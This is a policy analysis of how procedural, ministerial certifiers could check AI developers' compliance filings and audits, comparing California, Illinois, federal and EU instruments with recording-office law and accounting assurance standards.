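# Designing procedural certification roles for AI training runs and deployments

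## What a purely procedural certifier does

A procedural certifier is a person or body that checks a fixed list of conditions and signs a statement saying whether they were met. The certifier may not add a condition, waive one, or weigh one against another. Clerks who register cars and issue marriage licences work roughly like this. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could be certified in a similar way. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence that a model has gone through appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment.

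California's SB 53 (2025), as archived by AGORA, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. SB 53 has no certifier. If a legislature added one, the developer would file the report and the certifier would check it for the seven items. If all seven were there, she would have to sign. If one were missing, such as the supported languages, she would have to refuse and name the missing item. She could not base her decision on whether she thought the intended uses were reckless or the company had a terrible record.

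Nothing on that list measures danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their own frontier AI framework (the company's written rules for assessing and reducing such risks). A certifier can confirm that these summaries exist. Judging whether the assessments were any good is a different task, and most of the difficulty in designing the role comes from people wanting the certifier's signature to cover that too.

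### Models, training runs and deployment

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model whose original run used 8 × 10^25 operations therefore crosses the threshold if the developer then uses 3 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

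*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws the line by capability instead, counting a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, because capability bears more directly on risk than computing power does. This definition is probably closer to what people worry about, but it works less well for a certifier, who would have to pick the benchmarks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a developer can know its compute figure before training starts, but that the figure is only a screen, since later training can change what a model can do while using too little compute to cross the threshold.

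"Deployment" also needs careful definition. Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside tester mainly for evaluation does not count. A company could therefore use a model internally for months without deploying it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes three stages: research (including training), internal deployment to OpenAI's own employees, and external deployment. It requires a company safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A certifier that acted only before deployment, as SB 53 defines it, would have no role in the first two stages.

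### Certificates, licences, audits and approvals

People use these four words loosely, and a draft that mixes them up will give the certifier the wrong job.

A certificate is a signed statement of fact. A licence is permission. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the US Supreme Court quotes the federal definition, a "permit . . . or other form of permission". An approval is the consent of someone entitled to withhold it, usually given after weighing the considerations for and against. OpenAI's stage reviews are approvals because the company's reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient.

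Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which assures others that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Within an audit, they distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a training compute figure. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or a company. A procedural certifier does verification but not evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want their auditors to have much more freedom than that, including to set their own metrics and adjust the scope of an audit as issues come up.

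An audit need not affect what a company is allowed to do. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither makes an audit a condition of doing business there, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In Broadband Breakfast's profile *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless other tools back them up.

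A certificate gets its force from the law around it. If a statute forbids release without the certificate, the certificate works as a licence, even though the person signing it does not grant permission. For example, the British Standards Institution (BSI) has begun assessing high-risk biometric systems under the procedure in the EU's AI Act, as Biometric Update reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Until BSI is formally designated under the Act, its assessments only help customers prepare. After designation, much the same checks could support the certification that some products need before they go on sale.

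### Ministerial and discretionary acts

A purely procedural certifier performs what lawyers have long called a ministerial act, which an official must perform once certain facts exist, whatever the official thinks of the result. A discretionary act leaves the official a choice among lawful outcomes. Section 15369 of the California Code of Regulations, which includes dog licences among its examples, describes a ministerial decision as one with "little or no personal judgment" about the wisdom of a project, in which the official applies fixed standards to the facts as presented.

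Recording a deed is the most useful everyday example. Under California's Government Code section 27201, a county recorder "shall" accept a document if the law authorises its recording, the applicant has paid the fees and taxes, the document can be indexed and photographed, and it meets the other recording requirements. The recorder may not refuse it for "lack of legal sufficiency".

*Jackson v. County of Amador* (2010), a California Court of Appeal decision, shows that a purely procedural certifier may have to accept fraudulent papers if they are in proper form. Jewel Jackson owned two rental houses. Her brother fraudulently made out a power of attorney in his own favour, used it to sign both houses over to himself, had a notary acknowledge the papers, and took them to the recorder, who recorded them. He then told the tenants to leave. Jackson lost the rent, fell behind on her mortgages,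 and sued the county, arguing that the recorder should have spotted the fraud. She lost because the papers carried a notary's certificate in proper form and met the statutory conditions, so the recorder had to record them.

Ministerial work can be difficult. Under the same Californian regulation, a building permit is ministerial if the official checks only that zoning allows the structure, that it meets the strength requirements in the building code, and that the applicant has paid. Checking structural strength takes training, but the act is still ministerial because the code fixes the right answer. In *Alliance to End Chickens as Kaporos v New York City Police Dept* (2018), the New York Court of Appeals distinguished reasoned judgement, which can produce "different acceptable results", from a ministerial act, which has a "compulsory result".

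### Mandamus

The distinction matters in practice because of mandamus, a court order directing a public official to perform a legal duty. According to the Michigan Courts' guide *Mandamus*, a claimant must prove that they have a clear legal right to the act, that the official has a clear legal duty to perform it, that the act is ministerial, and that no other adequate remedy exists. In one of the guide's cases, Detroit's city clerk and election commission kept an initiative off the ballot because of what it proposed, even though the petition had met the signature requirements. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that putting the initiative on the ballot was a ministerial act and that the officials should not have considered its substance.

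The order is much weaker when the decision is discretionary. A court can require the official to decide, but cannot choose the outcome. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court applied the same limit to federal agencies, using the example of a statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain rules. A court could order the Commission to issue the rules promptly, but could not dictate their content.

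So a developer who sues a purely procedural certifier, with a complete file, can win the signature itself. If the statute lets the certifier exercise judgement, the developer can win only an answer, and the answer may be no. (Mandamus runs against public officials. A draft that gives the job to a private firm has to supply some substitute.)

### A three-part test for any draft

Three questions sort a real procedural certifier from a regulator with a modest title.

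1. Is the list closed? If the text lets the certifier consider "other relevant factors", or ask for whatever further evidence seems useful, it is open.
2. Can two competent people reach different answers on the same file? Honest mistakes don't count here. The question is whether both answers could be defensible.
3. Does the certifier choose the consequence? A certifier who can attach conditions, shorten a suspension or let a developer off with a warning is deciding something.

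A purely procedural role gets yes, no and no.

| Draft | Closed list? | Can competent people differ? | Certifier chooses the consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorder accepting a deed | Yes | Hardly ever | No |
| Check that SB 53's seven items are present | Yes | Rarely | No, if the statute fixes it |
| Check that a developer's safeguards are "adequate" | Yes | Yes | Depends on the statute |
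| Audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose | No | Yes | No |
| Review with De Mooy's five outcomes | Yes, if the thresholds are public | Often | Yes |

The proposal in the bottom row is close to purely procedural. De Mooy wants government review of models to end in one of five results: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. Each would need written reasons tied to published standards. That would constrain the reviewer considerably, but the reviewer would still have to choose among the five results.

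Drafts most often fail on the second question, and even wording that looks factual can fail it. In *Matter of Rye Ridge Park, LLC v Village of Rye Brook* (2026), a New York appeal court treated whether a village park had been "constructed" as a discretionary determination. A criterion can also require judgement if it leaves the method of checking open. Michigan's guide cites a ruling that a state board's review of petition signatures was not ministerial, because the board had discretion over how to conduct it. An AI criterion would have the same problem if it set a compute limit without specifying how to count the operations.

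### Why anyone would want this

The best argument for a purely procedural certifier is predictability, because a developer facing a closed list of requirements can work out its own result before it files. The review of new models lacked that predictability in the summer of 2026. According to De Mooy, it ran without published criteria or defined timelines in the weeks after Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary pre-release access for the government. In the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a gated rollout that lasted two weeks.

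De Mooy also objects that discretion rests on relationships and, too often, on politics. A certifier with no discretion has little to offer a minister or chief executive who pressures her. This protection is partial, since anyone who wants a favour can still try to influence the people who write the list or the facts that go into the file.

Speed is the next attraction. The certifier has no competing interests to balance, and a ministerial label can remove other procedures too: in California a project that needs only ministerial approval is exempt from the state's environmental review, as Hanson Bridgett (2020) explains. (That creates a temptation to apply the label to decisions that do involve judgement.)

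The legal durability of a procedural certifier's decisions is mixed. A correct ministerial signature is hard to challenge because the only question is whether the file met the list. But a certifier who misreads a closed list doesn't get the deference that courts give to discretionary decisions. In *Rye Ridge*, the judges noted that a decision with a rational basis stands even if a different one would also have been reasonable.

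### The main worry, and the two errors

The obvious danger is that a certifier follows the procedure correctly and signs off on something unsafe. Jackson's recorder did the job properly, and a fraud still went onto the public record. This is tolerable for deeds because other people are responsible for the judgements the recorder doesn't make. The notary is supposed to establish who is signing, and Jackson's claim against her notary ended in a settlement. Courts decide whether a document is legally sufficient.

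Frontier AI has weaker versions of both protections. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could decay into a "checkbox exercise", and warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A list that was sensible when a legislature passed it may therefore be out of date when a certifier applies it. Unlike a forged deed, which a court can undo, model weights that strangers have copied cannot be recalled. A certifier who sees a danger outside the list can at most have a duty to refer it to someone with the power to act.

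Whoever wrote the list is responsible for that failure. The certifier can err by signing when the criteria are unmet, or by refusing or delaying when they are met. California's Government Code section 27203 covers both errors for recorders, who owe damages if they neglect or refuse to record a proper document within a reasonable time, or if they record a document negligently, untruly or in a manner the law does not allow. A court can also review a refusal under the section, and if it finds that the document was recordable, the recorder pays the filing fees and records it.

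By default, a wrongful refusal gets more attention than a wrongful signature. A developer whose release is blocked knows about it immediately and has every reason to sue, and in Michigan it could seek money for the delay even if the official eventually signed. The developer has no reason to contest a wrongful signature, and the people put at risk may never hear of it. If they do, mandamus may not help them, since Michigan's courts have long tended to refuse the order to claimants whose right is one that citizens generally share. Without a counterweight, litigation will therefore push a certifier towards signing. Michigan election law has one such counterweight. Removing the names of properly challenged candidates from a ballot is itself a ministerial act, so officials must do it when a challenge is valid. An AI statute could give rivals or members of the public a similar right to challenge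 a certificate.

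## What current AI laws and bills ask auditors and officials to certify

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a certificate before a frontier training run can proceed. The closest requirement is a filing rule in Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year) may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement lists the developer's business names, Illinois office addresses, beneficial owners and contacts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

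The filing requirement does well on the three-part test. The list is closed, two competent clerks would rarely disagree about whether a filing includes an address, and the statute itself bars a developer that hasn't filed. But the filing identifies the company's owners and contains no information about the model. The penalty is also small. At $1,000 a day, it comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest developer covered.

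The audits in these laws and bills have the opposite problem. They require auditors to make judgements about risk, and developers can train and release models before the audits are done.

### The Illinois audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The lead auditor signs a report that states whether the developer substantially complied and covers any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

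Two law firms differ on what the auditor checks. According to Morrison Foerster, it is compliance with the Act's requirements for frontier AI frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as compliance with the Act's obligations in general. If a developer took five days to report a critical safety incident, when the Act allows 72 hours, the auditor would have to consider that breach under the broader reading, but under the narrower one she might consider it only through the framework's provisions on incident response. Anyone copying the Illinois model should specify in the text which reading applies.

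The word "substantially" causes more trouble. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release, then makes ten releases in a year and runs the test before nine of them. The tenth is a small update, and its test finishes two days after the release with a clean result. One auditor could reasonably call this substantial compliance with a minor lapse. Another could call it a material deviation, because the purpose of the promise was to test before release. Neither auditor would be mistaken, so the question is discretionary.

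Auditors also check the developer against promises that it wrote for itself. A developer can easily break a promise to test before every release, and an auditor can easily check whether it did, but a promise to test "where appropriate" is very hard to break. SB 315 limits the developer's freedom a little by listing topics that the framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A developer can still cover a topic vaguely, and an annual audit gives it a reason to do so.

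An unfavorable audit doesn't stop a developer from training or releasing models. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation, though, and the attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit report could become evidence in that case.

### California vets the auditors

California first planned to certify AI models but ended up vetting auditors instead. In early drafts of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, the attorney general would have designated private organisations for renewable three-year terms. These organisations would have certified the safety of AI models and applications, and decertified any that failed to meet their requirements. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the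 claimant showed otherwise.

The bill no longer had either feature when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates certain AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must write the criteria for designation and consider, at a minimum, an applicant's ability to assess risk, technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses.

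The agency has broad discretion. It must "consider" these qualities, it may consider others, and two officials could easily disagree about whether a firm's expertise is sufficient. This discretion is probably unavoidable when a state decides whom to trust, but it means that a procedural certificate based on an IVO's work would also depend on the agency's judgement about that IVO.

Audits under SB 813 remain voluntary, and designation is not a state endorsement of any model. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, accurately describes the framework as voluntary and flexible and gives January 1 as its starting date.

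The companion law, AB 1405, is closer to ministerial. From January 1, 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. This requirement can stop an auditor from working, but it can't stop a developer from training or deploying a model. A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, so an audit of a developer's controls for meeting SB 53 seems to count. To register, an auditor provides its name, contact details and certifications, the laws it audits under, a description of its services, and an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards. An official can check most of that list without forming an opinion of the auditor.

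According to Mondaq's summary of AB 1405, every covered audit report must set out its scope, results, remedies for any deficiencies and limitations, and describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also contain a signed and dated compliance statement. The amount of judgement this statement requires will depend on the rule being audited. An auditor can check compliance with a 15-day reporting deadline by comparing two dates, but auditors could disagree about whether a company met a duty to take reasonable precautions.

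Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on September 18, 2026, then moved the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027. (Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027 as the date for opening the auditor registry, so that date needs checking against the order.) The order also gave the agency until November 16, 2026 to recommend whether California should go further. The options include placing IVOs on site at frontier companies, having IVOs verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and requiring a government-verified "kill switch". Any of these could create work for a certifier, but none has yet become a condition of training or releasing a model.

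### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text on the subject is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require a compliance audit from some developers and a much broader risk assessment from the largest.

The compliance audit in section 4(c) applies to "large" developers, which the bill defines as companies that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A laboratory that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over those three years would be large under the federal bill, but its revenue would exempt it from the Illinois audit.

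The bill would require a third party to report every year on whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own frontier AI framework. The report would also describe material deviations and the reasons for them, assess internal controls in detail, and recommend improvements. The lead auditor would sign to certify "the results of the audit", which include judgements as well as facts. This wording has the same weakness as the Illinois wording, although the bill at least makes clear that compliance is measured against the framework. The Under Secretary for AI Security, a Commerce Department official, would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would leave developers less room for vague promises if the requirements were precise.

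Section 5 applies to "very large" developers, those that over the same 36 months took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a federally licensed IVO for ongoing assessment, including of models it uses only internally. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

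The bill defines that phrase as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. To apply it, an IVO has to estimate both how likely a model is to contribute to, for example, a mass-casualty attack and how much good it will do in medicine, software and everything else, then compare them. That judgment is very poorly suited to a procedural certifier, because two excellent assessors could disagree by a factor of a hundred on the probability alone.

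### What the IVO's signature would certify

The drafters didn't ask the IVO to certify the answer to that question. At least every six months the IVO would submit an assessment report, and its lead partner would sign to certify four things:

1. The report is accurate and omits no material information.
2. The IVO was qualified to conduct the assessment.
3. The IVO is free from conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them.
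4. The assessment complied with the regulations.

All four concern the IVO and its work, so an IVO could sign truthfully even if its report found a developer's safeguards wholly inadequate. A company could also accurately announce that a licensed IVO had "certified" its assessment, whatever the assessment found.

These statements need much less judgement than the assessment does, but they aren't all ministerial. The third comes closest, if the regulations define a conflict by facts such as shareholdings or past employment. A clerk could check the second if "qualified" just means holding a licence, but if it means having the right people to assess this particular model, certifying it requires an opinion. The fourth may or may not require judgement, since the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for assessments and might use words like "appropriate". The first requires someone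 to decide what is material. It is also odd to certify the accuracy of a report that consists partly of opinions. On the most natural reading, the signer vouches that the facts in the report are correct and that the opinions are the IVO's own.

Another problem is that the IVO would be certifying itself. The bill does not provide for a separate certifier, who could check the licence, the conflict declarations and whether the report includes every required part.

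The developer has 14 days from receiving the report to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended corrective actions. The IVO then has seven days to give a separate signed opinion, in its "professional judgment", on whether those actions are adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary the opinion and a summary of the key findings.

The bill's best idea for anyone drafting a procedural role is to separate the two signatures. The factual certification and the opinion are different documents with different wording, so readers can tell which one they have. A statute could attach automatic consequences to the factual certification without treating the opinion as fact.

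The bill doesn't do that. Suppose that an IVO reports serious weaknesses in a company's defences against cyber misuse, and the company had planned a release for day 10. None of the three deadlines would delay the release. The developer has to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the bill leaves it to later regulations to decide when corrective action becomes compulsory. A developer that failed to retain an IVO or file its papers could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. An adverse opinion carries no penalty of its own. (The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order, but on a separate finding of imminent catastrophic risk.)

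Before any IVO could sign anything, the Under Secretary would have to license it, which requires a large judgement that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after enactment, and developers would then have to retain an IVO within a year of the first licence being granted to one with spare capacity. If everyone used the time allowed, the first assessment report could arrive about two years after the bill became law.

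The US House of Representatives bill contains one real precondition, in section 4(k), which works like the one in Illinois. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers identity, addresses, ownership and contacts. The penalty would be $10,000 a day.

### The bill after the November elections

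The FRONTIER Act was still a bill at the start of December 2026. It was introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan as the leading sponsors, and referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would require developers to report more kinds of safety incident and would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with little human involvement. Those audits would bear much more directly on training runs than the July text does.

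The rewrite also matters for Illinois and California. The July text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this bar targeted. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that replaces the bar with a minimum standard, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

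If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Its section numbers and wording are therefore a poor basis for a design, but its separation of the two signatures is worth copying whether or not the bill passes.

Under SB 315, Illinois can designate a federal regime that imposes equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits. A developer that meets the federal requirements then counts as complying with the matching Illinois ones. The state agency makes another discretionary decision here, determining what counts as "substantially equivalent" in consultation with the attorney general.

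### Federal review without a published list

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, is the basis for the voluntary federal reviews. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". De Mooy reports that the White House later decided to keep the framework secret.

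The three-part test is almost impossible to apply because the process is secret. Outsiders can't read the list, so they can't tell whether it is closed. De Mooy found that the thirty-day period had no defined starting point, no stated grounds for extension and no stated consequence on expiry. Roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access to models under this process, with no published criteria for choosing them. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

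According to De Mooy, a company gets to say that its model successfully completed the review in return for cooperating. That claim would work in the market rather like a certificate, but customers would have no way of finding out what the review involved.

The government did stop one model, Anthropic's Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide for nineteen days. Sexton (2026), in the Third Way memo *Check Before Launch*, traces the directive to another company's discovery of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. That company alerted administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton points out that no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order. The government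 eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

A procedural certificate would not have protected Anthropic by itself. Even if a certifier had confirmed every item on a list in May, export-control officials would have had the same powers in June. A certificate protects a developer from officials' later discretion only if the statute also limits that discretion, for instance by requiring officials to identify a new fact that the certificate didn't cover. It also isn't obvious that a developer should have complete protection, since people often find jailbreaks after release.

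On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could carry on after a bad audit, or drop the auditor, without breaking any law. It may still get boards used to reading outside reports.

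### External evaluators in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 doesn't require a certificate from an outside assessor. The certification bodies that may examine some high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, have no equivalent role for general-purpose models.

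The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further for companies that choose to sign its safety and security chapter. They commit to having both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. A signatory can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the company has searched properly and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from external evaluators.

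A procedural certifier could check that an external report exists, who wrote it and when. The exceptions would be harder to check, because a claim that a model is "at least as safe" requires its own evaluation. The evaluators supply evidence but don't decide whether the company may release the model. The European Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and an official makes that judgement too.

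### Whether assessment should be able to block a release

In a Third Way memo, Sexton argues for mandatory vetting to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" and for blocking the release of any model that fails. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone, public or private, to make that judgement before release, which is accurate for the July text.

Sexton thinks either CAISI or licensed IVOs could act as the filter. CAISI is already a government testing body and could draw on classified information. But Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year, and he worries about slow decisions and White House interference. Licensed IVOs might move faster and be harder for politicians to pressure, but the laboratories would be paying them, which could lead them to approve releases without real scrutiny. Either body would be exercising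 discretion, and "safe to release" clearly fails the second question of the three-part test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants final decisions to stay with government. Private assessors could still gather evidence under that arrangement, as long as their signatures didn't determine whether a model was safe enough.

The Center for Democracy and Technology is more concerned with what happens after an assessment, and Bogen's argument that outside testing needs other tools to back it up applies to almost everything in this section. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Attaching heavy consequences to a poor measurement could block a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

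These positions leave a fairly specific job for a procedural certifier. A statute could delay a release until an accountable body has judged the model's safety, and require the certifier to confirm that the judgement exists, covers that model and came from someone with the authority to make it. Whether the release could go ahead would then depend on facts the certifier can check, and the accountable body would remain responsible for judging safety. None of the instruments in the table works this way.

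| Instrument | Who signs or files | What the statement covers | Judgement needed | Can it stop anything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 disclosure statement (from January 2027) | Developer | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Almost none | Yes, on paper: no development or deployment in Illinois without it |
| Illinois SB 315 audit (from 2028) | Lead auditor | Substantial compliance, deviations, internal controls | Considerable | No |
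| California AB 1405 registration (compulsory from 2029) | Auditor | Its own details, services and procedures | Little | Only an unregistered auditor |
| California AB 1405 audit report | Auditor | Compliance, with scope, results and limitations | Depends on the rule under audit | No |
| California SB 813 designation | State agency | The auditor's expertise and independence | Considerable | No |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) filing (bill) | Developer | Identity, addresses, owners, contacts | Almost none | Yes, on paper |
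| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) audit (bill) | Lead auditor | Audit results, including substantial compliance | Considerable | No |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 certification (bill) | IVO's lead partner | Accuracy, qualification, no conflicts, compliance with the rules | Some | No |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 opinion (bill) | IVO's lead partner | Whether the developer's response is adequate | Very great | Not by itself |
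| Executive Order 14409 review | No published signatory | Unpublished | Impossible to tell | Not under the order |
| Export-control directive of June 2026 | Federal government | An order, with no certificate | Very great | Yes, and it did |
| White House Accord | External auditor | No legally fixed content | Depends on the engagement | No |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators | Results of model evaluations | Considerable | Not by itself |

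## Choosing the statement to be certified

Whoever drafts a procedural certificate has to choose the statement that the certifier signs. Suppose a developer must test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. The certifier could state that the file contains a test report, that the developer ran the tests, that the model scored below a limit, that the filter against cyber misuse works, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. A press office could call any of these a cyber safety certificate, but they require very different amounts of judgement from the certifier.

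| Kind of statement | Example | What the signer has to judge | Can a procedural certifier sign it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A document exists | The file contains a cyber test report dated before the release | Almost nothing | Yes |
| A procedure took place | The developer ran all 40 tests on the legal list | Whether the evidence is good enough | Yes, if the law says what evidence she needs |
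| A measurement fell within a limit | The model passed no more than 10 of the 40 tests | How to run and score the tests | Yes, if the law fixes the method |
| A control works | The filter stops people from using the model for cyberattacks | Which attacks to try and how many failures to tolerate | No, unless the law substitutes a defined test |
| The risk is acceptable | The remaining cyber risk is low enough for release | Likelihood, harm and benefit, and how to trade them off | No |

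A certifier can easily check one thing and sign another. If she reads a log with 40 entries, she knows that the log exists. If she then signs that the developer ran 40 tests, she is trusting whoever wrote the log, much as Jackson's county recorder trusted the notary. She could watch the tests instead, or get the records directly from an outside laboratory that ran them. If neither is practical, the certificate should say that the log records 40 tests. This claim is weaker but true, and readers can see that she did not confirm the tests were run.

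The law can replace "the filter works" with a measurable statement that a certifier could sign, such as "the filter blocked at least 990 of 1,000 requests in a sealed test set". Unlike the original claim, this statement doesn't cover attacks missing from the test set. Whoever chose the requests and the threshold of 990, rather than the certifier, decided what counts as working.

The statement "the risk is acceptable" cannot be fixed in a similar way. The certifier can confirm only that an accountable body has judged the risk acceptable, perhaps after reading the developer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

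### How auditors separate these statements

Accountants sell different services for different statements, and the closest to procedural certification is the agreed-upon procedures engagement. *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the rules for it. The accountant and the client agree on a list of checks, and the accountant performs them and reports the factual results without giving an opinion. Different accountants performing the same checks should get equivalent results, which is almost exactly the second question of the three-part test.

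The standard includes a sample letter about a company's purchasing. For every contract worth more than $25,000, the accountant checks the bidding records to determine whether at least three approved contractors bid. She gives no view on whether the company buys wisely. In a similar letter for AI, she could check whether the model version named in each test report is the one the company released.

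The standard also lists verbs that usually describe a check clearly, including "compare", "trace", "inspect", "recalculate" and "observe". It warns that readers can interpret "material", "significant" and "reasonable" differently. It also warns against writing "we certify" about findings, because the phrase suggests an assurance opinion. A statute that requires an accountant to sign a "certificate" should therefore define the word as a statement of factual findings.

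Two features of these engagements don't suit a ministerial role. The client normally helps to choose the checks, so a developer that hired the accountant could push for easy ones. The legislature has to choose them instead, which the standard allows. An accountant must also turn down the job if she knows the checks are inappropriate for their purpose, but an official with a ministerial duty has to perform them anyway.

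In an assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers evidence and draws a conclusion from it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positively worded opinion, as ICAEW's *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)* explains. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything has come to her attention that suggests a material misstatement.

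Suppose a developer has run 39 of the 40 tests. The three engagements could produce these reports:

- **Agreed-upon procedures:** We compared the list of 40 tests with the log. The log has no entry for test 17.
- **Limited assurance:** Nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe that the company's claim to have completed the tests is materially misstated.
- **Reasonable assurance:** In our opinion, the company's claim to have completed the tests is correct in all material respects.

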